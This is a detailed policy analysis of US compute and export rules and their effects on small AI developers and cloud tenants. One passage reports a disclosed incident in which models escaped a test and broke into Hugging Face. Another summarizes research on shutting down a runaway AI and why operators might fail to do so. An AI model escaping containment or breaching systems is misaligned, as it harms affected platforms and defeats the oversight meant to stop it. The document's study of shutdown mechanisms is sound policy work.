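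Two weeks after the California legislature passed SB 1047, Commerce proposed a federal reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It covered American companies and individuals, and anyone located in the United States, who did either of these things or planned to within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second.

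The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule under which covered companies would have to notify Commerce every quarter. Commerce would then send questions, which the companies would have to answer within 30 days. The questions would cover, among other things, whether their models could withstand cyberattacks and how easily hostile governments or groups could misuse them. After filing a notice, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that every quarter for seven quarters.

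A cloud company with a large enough cluster would have had to report the cluster even if the company trained no models. But the topics listed for Commerce's questions did not include customers, only training plans, ownership and protection of model weights, and safety test results. A developer that rented chips would have reported its own training run, which would have given it more control over what the government learned than under the foreign-customer proposal. The draft did not define possession, so a developer that leased an entire cluster could not tell whether it also had to report the cluster.

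Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Commerce certified that the rule would have no significant impact on a substantial number of small businesses, which in this industry have at most $47 million in yearly revenue, because small businesses do not usually have access to so much computing power. But venture-funded labs can rent hundreds of millions of dollars' worth before they have much revenue.

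A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and Commerce planned a separate survey for training runs above it. A run of that size takes about 70,000 H100-hours and costs $315,000 at Nebius's rate, an amount many start-ups and university groups could pay.

Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds, though a published threshold at least lets developers plan.

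AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed the proposal as not finalized, based on a copy from November 15. Two months later, President Trump revoked the executive order that called for the reports. No final rule is known to have followed.

### What later laws and bills ask of compute providers

The table compares these two measures with the main ones that followed, as of the end of November 2026.

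| Measure | Who carries the main duties | Duty on a company that only rents out compute | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of covered models | Identify large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed |
| Commerce reporting proposal | Developers and owners of large clusters | Report large clusters every quarter | No final rule known |
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers | None | Law |
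| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers | None | Law |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Frontier developers | None reported | In committee, with a rewrite under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Companies that operate and sell large models | None | In committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Large developers | None reported | Shared privately with Congress |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* is the closest successor to SB 1047. It dropped the clause that would have required operators of private computing clusters to check their customers, but kept the earlier bill's plan for a public cluster called CalCompute. SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

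The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This definition applies whether a lab rents or owns its chips. Requirements vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that they include published information about models, risk-management plans, incident reports and outside review. Neither account mentions a duty on compute providers.

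Trahan, one of the bill's two lead authors, has been reworking it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these changes involves cloud companies. By November 26 she had published a summary but no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

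Anthropic's draft bill builds on a framework that covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Reflection's contract to rent compute from SpaceX is worth $1.8 billion a year, so Reflection could be covered if that counts as research spending. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties for developers and outside evaluators but no role for compute providers.

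Congress has been more willing to regulate data centers over electricity and pollution. One House bill would require operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts to report their environmental impact every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 50 megawatts would power roughly 35,000 chips, well below SB 1047's threshold when capacity is measured in 16-bit operations. A Senate permitting bill would require reports on data centers' electricity load, as Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains. Neither bill is about identifying data centers' customers. Bills that concern access to rented chips, such as the Remote Access Security Act and the Cloud Security Act, are aimed at foreign users.

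### Who would carry out a shutdown order

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. The order would go to a company that operates the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and the department would get no direct access to its servers.

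A company that only rents out chips does not fit this definition, though a cloud company that also ran a large model and sold access to it could. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year, so the list of covered companies could grow. But the bill's duties concern a company's own AI system, which makes them hard to extend to a company that only rents out chips.

A company that receives an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order would stay in force while the request was pending, and the request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. A small developer whose product runs on the suspended model would be notified where practicable but would have no right to petition under the bill.

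Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast noted that the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and systems offered to third parties, but that this breach began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill might therefore not have applied to the breach that prompted it. A shutdown duty on whoever runs the machines, like the one in SB 1047, would not depend on whether the developer had released the model.

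The government has few other ways to stop a system quickly. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concluded that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a runaway system's electricity at short notice. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. On-site backup power adds to the difficulty, since it kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

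The paper sets out six escalating steps, from monitoring to disconnection from the grid. At the second step, cloud providers can cut network access or revoke credentials. At the fourth, the data-center operator shuts down the facility. This can fail if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and getting a court order to overcome a refusal takes time. A standing duty on operators would help with unwillingness but not the other two problems.

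SB 1047's threshold was too high to cover the case that most concerns Colgan and colleagues. They imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, fine-tunes it for cyber operations and runs it in leased space in a shared data center. The original developer has no control over the fine-tuned system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the system could run at a site much too small to count as a cluster under SB 1047. If the firm earned less than $500 million from the system, the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover it either.

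### Arguments over a domestic duty

The case for including American customers is that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when an American company trains it. A provider can measure and stop an American project as easily as a foreign one. With thresholds as high as those of 2024, the government would have few providers to supervise.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could use a mandatory kill switch quickly enough to solve problems such as cyber intrusions. He also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His first objection is weaker against SB 1047's clause, which required operators to be able to shut customers down but gave officials no new power to order a shutdown. His second applies to cloud companies as much as to developers.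 Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left unclear who may shut down what, and when. SB 1047 let the operator decide when to shut a customer down.

Privacy is a more serious concern for small developers than SB 1047's provision on personal data suggests, because the information they would most want to protect is commercial. A lab renting computing power from Google would have had to discuss its business purpose, and whether it planned to train a very large model, with a competing model developer. The bill exempted developers' safety protocols and audit reports from California's public-records law, but its clause on computing-cluster operators contained no such exemption for customer records that operators gave the Attorney General.

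The burden on small clouds depends almost entirely on the threshold. At 10^20 operations per second, most of them would have had no duties in 2024, which would have made them an obvious alternative for anyone who wanted to avoid the checks. A threshold low enough to cover the shared data center in the Brown scenario would bring in many small clouds, which are least able to afford the fixed cost of a compliance program. It would also subject far more small developers to the checks. Keeping the threshold at 10^20 would have had a similar effect over time, because clouds need fewer chips to reach it as chips get faster.

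## The AI Diffusion Rule: licensing chips and model weights worldwide

SB 1047 and the federal reporting proposal concerned computing inside the United States. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that applied worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required companies to have an export license, or qualify for an exception, to send advanced AI chips or the weights of the largest closed models to any other country. An export license is government permission to send a controlled item abroad, or to transfer it once it is abroad.

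Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice nobody had to follow it.

### Three groups of countries

The US had required licenses for advanced chips going to China since 2022. In 2023 it extended the requirement to more countries and to restricted-country companies wherever they operated. A restricted-country company is one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export rules, which includes China). Those controls aimed to keep even small numbers of chips from particular buyers. The Diffusion Rule added limits on large numbers of chips going to buyers not suspected of wrongdoing.

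It covered every chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some weaker chips that pack a lot of processing power into a small area. A single H100, at about 15,800, is far above that. The treatment of a sale depended on the buyer's country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sorts the countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 is the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies there could generally buy without a license.
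- Tier 2 is everyone not in the other two tiers, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Singapore. Each country had a cap. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120.
- Tier 3 is Macau and the arms-embargo group, where Commerce would normally refuse a license, as before.

The rule's restrictions depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where it was located, so the German branch of a Polish company could not use the exception for allies. It is unclear whether the branch fell under a cap, because the licensing policy favored approval for shipments to Germany but also applied the caps to companies headquartered in Poland.

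### The caps and the exceptions

Commerce set every quantity in TPP. The table converts them to H100s.

| Provision | Aggregate TPP | H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-volume shipment that the seller must announce to Commerce beforehand | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Low-volume exception, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ally exception: purchases large enough for Commerce to want the buyer's certificate | 253 million | 16,000 |
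| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap if the government gives security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |

The national cap limited cumulative shipments rather than shipments per year. Commerce would apply a presumption of approval to license applications until licensed shipments reached the cap, and would refuse applications after that. An applicant had to attach a firm purchase order, though the order could depend on getting the license, and generally had one year to ship. Commerce promised to post running totals online so that buyers could see how much of a cap remained. The cap was the same for every country in the tier, so India had the same allowance as Poland despite having roughly forty times the population. Large data-center owners could apply for separate authorizations with much bigger quotas, which did not count against the country's cap.

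The low-volume exception was the provision most useful to a small developer. It let a company outside the arms-embargo group receive about 1,700 H100s per calendar year without a license. The buyer certified that it was within the limit, and the seller sent Commerce a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. But the chips had to come directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. The limit also applied to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a start-up owned by a larger company shared one allowance with the parent's other businesses.

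The ally exception set no limit on the quantity of chips. The buyer signed a single certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training a model big enough to fall under the new control on weights. A Canadian cloud provider that bought chips this way would therefore have had to know where its largest customers were headquartered, even though the rule was nominally about selling hardware.

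### The control on model weights

Commerce gave the weights of advanced closed models their own export classification, 4E091. It covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Sending these weights abroad, or transferring them between parties within a foreign country, required a license. Commerce would normally refuse a license if the recipient was headquartered outside Tier 1. Recipients based in Tier 1 could get the weights without a license if security conditions were met. Letting foreigners use a model over the internet needed no license, because the weights stayed where they were.

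Weights that a developer had published were exempt, whatever their size. Commerce judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could also train an open model further and keep the result closed, as long as the regulation's limit on additional training was met: 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the training total, whichever was higher. The explanatory text gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25. At Nebius's rate, the difference between the two figures would cost about $16 million in computing.

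A closed model could also escape the control if it was no bigger than it needed to be to match the best open one. Commerce would estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model as capable as the best open model on a range of common benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt. In effect the threshold was

threshold = max(10^26, operations needed to match the best open model)

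so it would start at 10^26 and rise as open models improved. Commerce specified that better algorithms should not bring the second number down again. The reasoning was that nobody would bother to steal weights inferior to those they could download. A developer could rely on official guidance, if any existed, or ask Commerce to classify its model.

The rule's method of counting operations could cover developers whose own training runs used far fewer than 10^26 operations. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a lab spends 9 × 10^24 operations on its own model and takes a fifth of its training data from a closed model trained with 10^26. The lab's total is then about 1.1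 × 10^26, and 4E091 applies. Companies that sell access to closed models often do not disclose how much computing they used to train them, so the lab might be unable to calculate its total.

### Foreign developers on American-owned clouds

The control on weights also affected foreign companies that rented chips. If a company headquartered outside Tier 1 trained a model above the threshold on an American cloud, it would presumably want to take the weights home, which required a license that Commerce would probably refuse. Commerce therefore listed this situation among its "red flags" for exporters. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. Commerce warned that a provider that went ahead without taking these steps might have aided a violation.

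The explanatory text described this red flag as a warning for cloud providers in the United States serving American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The red flag itself was not limited to those cases and applied to computing services for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside Tier 1.

Commerce also claimed jurisdiction over model weights produced in other countries if the developer had used chips subject to US export rules. An Indian lab that trained a closed model on H100s in Mumbai, using more than 10^26 operations, would have needed US permission to transfer the weights to another company in the same city.

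This required much less of providers than the January 2024 identification scheme. Providers did not have to check every foreign customer or report training runs to Commerce, and the trigger was a published number. They still needed to know who ultimately owned a customer and roughly how big its training run was.

### A start-up in India or Poland that wants 3,000 H100s

If the start-up wants to own the chips, it needs about 47 million TPP (3,000 chips × 15,800 TPP each). That is well over the low-volume limit, so it has three options.

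1. It can split the purchase between calendar years, taking 1,700 chips in December and 1,300 in January. This requires two certificates and no license.
2. It can apply for a license for all 3,000. The order would take up 6% of the country's cap, so the 17th start-up with the same plan would not get its full order.
3. It can rent. The owner of the chips then deals with the export rules, and the start-up needs no license, because nobody is exporting anything to it.

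The third option was almost unrestricted. At 40% utilization, 3,000 H100s perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and cost $29 million at Nebius's rate. That is an eleventh of the 10^26 threshold, which the start-up would need more than two and a half years to reach. Until then, a cloud provider could serve it from Virginia or Frankfurt without asking about exports of weights, unless training data from a closed model raised its operation count.

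The caps mainly restricted who could own chips and where those chips could be installed. They would have affected a small developer that rented computing power only indirectly, through prices or a shortage of local capacity. A local shortage could still matter to a start-up whose customers or government wanted data kept in the country.

The low-volume exception also let a company based in Tier 1 buy chips for someone else to operate and count them against the operator's yearly limit instead of its own, though Commerce mentioned this only in the text of the exception. A French cloud company could apparently have installed 1,700 H100s a year in Warsaw for each start-up that would operate them.

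### A small lab that wants to host closed weights abroad

Suppose a Boston lab wants to run its closed 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster in São Paulo, owned by a Brazilian company, to give Brazilian users faster answers. If training the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, as Commerce counts them, the rule would have let the lab copy the weights to Brazil without a license. Most small labs would have been below this threshold.

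Now suppose the lab used the training data described above and its count comes to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Its model is probably weaker than the best open models. One passage of the explanatory text exempts any closed model less powerful than the best open model. But the regulation itself compares operations, not capability, and by that test the lab's model is controlled. The lab could ask Commerce for a ruling.

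If the answer is unfavorable, the lab may still be able to use the exception for companies based in Tier 1, provided that the São Paulo facility meets the security conditions. These include:

- annual certification by an accredited outside assessor, against a demanding US government security standard;
- storage of the weights on devices that no other organization uses;
- guards on patrol around the clock, or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response, and no windows in the core server areas;
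- vetting of staff, excluding anyone who has worked for the Chinese government or military.

A lab that rents its machines cannot arrange most of this itself, so it has to find a provider that already complies. In practice, that favors the big American clouds. It is also unclear whether the Brazilian owner of the machines would count as a recipient of the weights. If it did, the exception would not apply and Commerce would normally refuse a license.

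A more precise condition limited the lab to offering access through a narrow, carefully reviewed API if data could leave through an interface fast enough to extract the whole model within six months. At one byte per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fills 70 gigabytes. Extracting that over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, takes a rate of 4.4 kilobytes per second. That is roughly 1,100 tokens of text per second, which a moderately busy chatbot exceeds. An ordinary chatbot interface might well qualify as narrow enough, but renting customers direct access to the machine that holds the weights would not.

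The lab's easiest option would have been to keep the weights in the United States and serve Brazil over the internet. None of these conditions would then have applied, though answers would have arrived slightly later.

### Objections and the case for the rule

When the Commerce Department dropped the rule under President Trump, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with regulatory requirements and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

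The diplomatic complaint is understandable, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. A German company could resell chips to France freely but needed a license from Washington for a large sale to Poland, also a NATO ally. The rule also gave American negotiators something to trade, because Tier 2 governments could double their caps by giving security assurances.

For chip sellers, the main burden was needing a license or an exception for every foreign sale, most of which required certificates. Commerce expected this to add only 800 filings. It did not estimate how many developers the caps would restrict, and because the rule was exempt from the usual procedures, it did not analyze the effect on small businesses. Renting 1,700 H100s, the low-volume limit, for a year costs about $67 million at Nebius's rate. The developers directly affected would therefore have been those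 that could spend on that scale each year and wanted to own their chips outside Tier 1, and there cannot have been very many of them.

Commerce justified a worldwide license requirement by saying that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A list of forbidden destinations does not stop such purchases, but requiring a license for every large sale lets officials examine the buyer. Commerce worried even more about stolen weights, because a thief can copy them anywhere in an instant. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described these concerns as just as pressing after the policy changed, and noted that the Trump administration also wanted to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

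The low-volume exception is the weak point in this argument. It relied on buyers to certify their own totals, so ten front companies could together have collected 17,000 H100s in a year. Honest buyers could also accumulate chips, since the limit reset each January. Closing the gap would have meant investigating the small buyers that the exception was meant to protect.

Commerce also claimed that the caps would let Tier 2 countries develop any model "short of the frontier". But a single project using a country's whole allowance of 50,000 H100s would reach Commerce's own threshold of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The caps would have kept a country below that threshold only if many owners had shared the chips.

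### Non-enforcement and a withdrawn replacement

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents issued with the May 13, 2025 announcement. They covered chips used to train AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that companies had to do more checking as a result, even though the limits on friendly countries ended.

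The rule remained in the regulations. One version of the press release said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, and another said that it had "initiated" one. Repealing the rule required another regulation, which Commerce still had not issued a year later. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

Commerce came close to issuing a replacement in early 2026. On February 26 it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. The stated plan was to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Commerce then withdrew the rule, which the review office announced on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan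 Final Rule* (2026).

Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was, because a blanket decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule changed companies' obligations in practice. GAO said Commerce should therefore have submitted the decision to Congress, which can vote to overturn new rules. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only a first step toward repeal. GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal but not for the decision to stop enforcement. It also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

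This half-repeal caused at least one practical problem. Since 2023, sellers had needed a license to sell top chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in restricted countries, and the rule had moved that requirement into a new part of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing the new parts, companies did not know whether the older requirement still applied. Holland & Knight (2026) report that Commerce received questions about it. Sellers went a year without a clear answer, until Commerce confirmed in June 2026 that the requirement was still in force (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

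In August 2026 the government's online copy of its regulations, in eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, still contained the exception for allies.

### Evidence from a rule that nobody enforced

Commerce never applied the caps, so there is no data on how many licenses it would have refused or how long small buyers would have waited. Nobody knows whether cloud providers would have asked foreign customers about their model weights or simply turned them away. Chip orders between January and May 2025 would be weak evidence of the rule's effects, since buyers may have rushed to order before the deadline or held off in the hope that the new president would drop the rule.

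Malaysia's cap would have stopped data-center projects as large as Megaspeed's unless the owners had obtained a separate data-center authorization. Megaspeed, the intermediary in Johor, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts from a single data-center operator. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is enough for about 49,000 chips, nearly all of Malaysia's three-year allowance. Newer chips get more processing power from the same electricity, so a project of this size using them would have exceeded the allowance. Developers renting from these projects could still have moved to a cloud in another country.

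## Data-center authorizations and license conditions that bind tenants

Before November 2026, Commerce treated renting out computing power as a service outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) cites Commerce's earlier advice that the provider sends no goods, software or technology to the user. But Commerce could influence rentals wherever a data center needed its permission to buy chips. It could require the operator to check its tenants as a condition of approval. The operator would then write those checks into its contracts, which could bind a lab that had never dealt with the US government.

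### Approving a data center once

Shortly before the November 2026 rule, companies needed a license to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Applying separately for each shipment is slow for an operator that buys chips every few months. On October 2, 2024, Commerce offered an alternative, the Data Center Validated End-User authorization. It extended an older program for trusted buyers in China and India, most of them manufacturers. The rule in the Federal Register describes a process that works roughly like this:

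1. The operator, or a company that wants to sell to it, applies to Commerce.
2. The operator's government gives the United States assurances that the chips will be safe and put to secure use.
3. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews the application. A press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security lists "end customers" among the factors it considers.
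4. If the committee agrees, Commerce sends the operator a letter that lists the permitted items and any conditions.
5. Exporters can then ship to the data center without separate licenses, once the operator has certified that it will comply.

The authorization was available in any country where these chips needed a license, except those under a US arms embargo. Applicants had to provide:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or another exceptional circumstance prevented it;
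- details of the company's owners and its dealings with governments, armed forces and companies on US blacklists;
- the physical security, network controls and staff-access rules at each site;
- plans for cybersecurity, logging and monitoring, and responding to incidents;
- an estimate of how much computing power each type of use required;
- for cloud providers, the standard configuration of tenants' accounts and the way the provider manages their access;
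- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data center.

The Commerce Department expected ten applications. It counted them under an existing form that it estimated took 29 minutes to complete, though writing all these plans would probably take weeks.

Approved operators had to report to Commerce twice a year. Each report had to cover, as appropriate, the chips the operator had received, how it was using its computing power, and its current customers, with a description of each customer's use. Operators also had to let US officials inspect their records on site.

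The letter could add conditions suited to the site's risks. The rule's examples include barring people who work for "entities and/or countries of concern" or for a company on the Entity List (Commerce's export blacklist), and refusing such entities or countries computing power above certain thresholds, which it did not quantify.

An approved data center would have sent Commerce its customers' names and activities, whatever their nationality and however little they rented. The government would have learned much more about ordinary tenants this way than under the January 2024 proposal for American clouds.

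### From license condition to contract clause

Tenants have no agreement with Commerce, so the operator has to impose the conditions by contract. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends that data centers subject to the November 2026 rule have customers declare what they will use the chips for, including model training. It also recommends contracts that ban resale and use by restricted-country companies, and give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. The table applies the same approach to the 2024 program.

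| Condition on the data center | Clause a tenant would probably have to accept |
| --- | --- |
| Report customers and their use twice a year | The tenant describes its work and lets the operator send the description to the US government |
| Limit computing power for entities of concern | The tenant declares its owners, reports changes in ownership and does not resell capacity |
| Keep certain people out | The tenant names everyone who will log in, and their employers |
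| Log activity and admit inspectors | The tenant accepts monitoring and audits |
| Keep the chips at the approved site | The tenant may not move machines to another building |
| Accept that Commerce may change, suspend or revoke the authorization | The operator may suspend or end the service without compensation |

A data-center operator could lose its authorization for serving a prohibited tenant, so it would have had reason to make its tenant clauses stricter than the conditions they implemented. For example, a ban on people working for a country of concern could easily become a ban on all logins from China.

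The clauses in tenants' contracts could also outlast the conditions. Under the 2024 rule, the conditions on a chip ended once exporters no longer needed a license to send it to the destination country, but a tenant would still have had to renegotiate its contract to remove the clauses.

### A twelve-person lab in Abu Dhabi

Suppose a twelve-person London lab rents 500 H100s for 60 days in an Abu Dhabi data center approved under this program. At Nebius's rate, the lab pays about $3.2 million. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold in Biden's executive order. A Hong Kong fund owns 15% of the lab, and one of the lab's engineers is a contractor in Shenzhen.

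If the lab was still a customer, the operator would have had to name it in its next half-yearly report and describe how the lab was using the chips. "Training a language model" might have been enough, since the rule did not specify how much detail to give. A cautious operator would probably have asked the lab for more detail in case Commerce requested it.

The rule set no percentage of foreign ownership that would make a tenant an entity of concern, so the operator would have had to rely on its letter from Commerce or on its own judgment. Under the January 2024 proposal, by contrast, a 15% stake alone would not have made the fund's owner a beneficial owner.

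The sample conditions would have barred the contractor because of who he worked for, not because he was Chinese. If the London lab was his only employer, he could probably have logged in. But the operator would have had to check who else employed him, and might have found it easier to ask the lab to remove him from the project.

The lab might also want to sublet idle chips to another start-up. The operator could not have reported on that start-up's work without knowing about it, so it would probably have banned subletting. The ban could be expensive for a small lab, which may have to pay for chips that sit idle while it fixes a bug.

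The lab could have learned from the regulation that reports were going to Commerce. But the conditions for its data center were in the letter to the operator. The format of Commerce's public list of approved users had columns for the company, the eligible items and the locations, but not the conditions. Unless the operator shared the letter, the lab could not have told whether the US government required a refusal or the operator was just being cautious. The rule gave tenants no right to notice or appeal.

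### The universal and national versions

In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule split the program in two. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the change reflected how data centers work. One company may own the building, another may own the machines, and others may handle security or use the computing power.

The universal version let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries build data centers in many countries under a single authorization. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a company with this status could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in each country outside the allied group. The national version required separate approval for each country and was also open to companies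 from outside the allied group, except those from restricted countries.

The 7% limit favored large companies. A cloud company with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in one country, while one with 20,000 could have put only 1,400 there. Any eligible company could buy more than that, 1,700 a year, under the low-volume exception without meeting the universal program's security requirements. A company would have needed more than about 24,000 H100s for universal status to allow it more chips in a country than a single year's low-volume purchases.

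It is unclear whether Commerce ever approved a data center under any version of the authorization. The list of approved users it published with the October 2024 rule names chipmakers, equipment suppliers and other manufacturers in China and India, but no data centers. *New BIS License Types* (2025) reports that the US export filing system added codes in January 2025 for shipments under universal and national authorizations, but this shows only that officials were preparing for such shipments.

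After Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an operator considering an application would have had little reason to spend weeks on security plans for a program that might disappear. The November 2026 rule removed the Data Center Validated End-User authorization, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten report.

### Screening remote users of H200s in China

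Commerce has also used individual licenses to reach tenants. Since January 15, 2026, it has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of normally refusing them. To qualify, an exporter must submit several certifications, set out in the Federal Register (2026). Some concern supply: for example, shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. Others concern the data center's tenants:

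- The exporter must describe how the recipient checks its customers. The checks must prevent remote access by military and intelligence users, companies on the Entity List and other prohibited parties.
- It must list any intended cloud customers that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on them to any end user "not previously disclosed on the license or without authorization" from Commerce.
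- It must also verify that they will not give prohibited parties remote access, directly or indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips.

None of these certifications has a minimum size threshold. Suppose a ten-person start-up in Hangzhou rents eight H200s for a week to fine-tune a model for a hospital. The exporter must name the start-up if the data center already intends to serve it. The start-up may give the hospital the fine-tuned weights only if the license application disclosed the hospital or Commerce has authorized the transfer. The wording is loose enough that Commerce might require both disclosure and authorization.

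If the start-up published the weights online, as many Chinese developers do, anyone could download them, including people not disclosed in the application. The certification contains no exception for published models. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights, so on this point a small developer in China faces a stricter condition than the rule would have imposed on a small developer in India.

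The application is more likely to list an established company than a start-up founded after the exporter filed it. The rule does not specify how a data center can add a customer later, so a cautious operator might turn away new tenants until Commerce clarifies the process.

These tenants know more about the terms that bind them than tenants of an approved data center would have, because the main terms are in a public regulation. The Hangzhou start-up can read them before it signs, although the license could contain further conditions that the start-up never sees.

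The checks are hard to verify. An American exporter certifies what a data center in China will do, relying mostly on what the operator tells it, and the operator relies in turn on its tenants. The 2024 program required operators to admit US inspectors, but the H200 certifications do not. Commerce says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It expected the policy to add about 100 license applications a year.

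### Licenses and preapproved companies in the Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates, many of the conditions come from arrangements with particular companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in 2024, in a deal that included security commitments to the American and Emirati governments. The US Commerce Department has since licensed chip exports to Microsoft's data centers there and, in November 2025, to G42, subject to security and reporting requirements.

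The licenses are not public, and US export law generally keeps information from license applications confidential. A lab that rents from Microsoft or G42 can read its own contract and whatever the companies publish about their commitments, but it cannot compare the contract with the license to see which restrictions the US government required. Two labs doing identical work in neighboring data centers might face different questions because their providers negotiated different terms.

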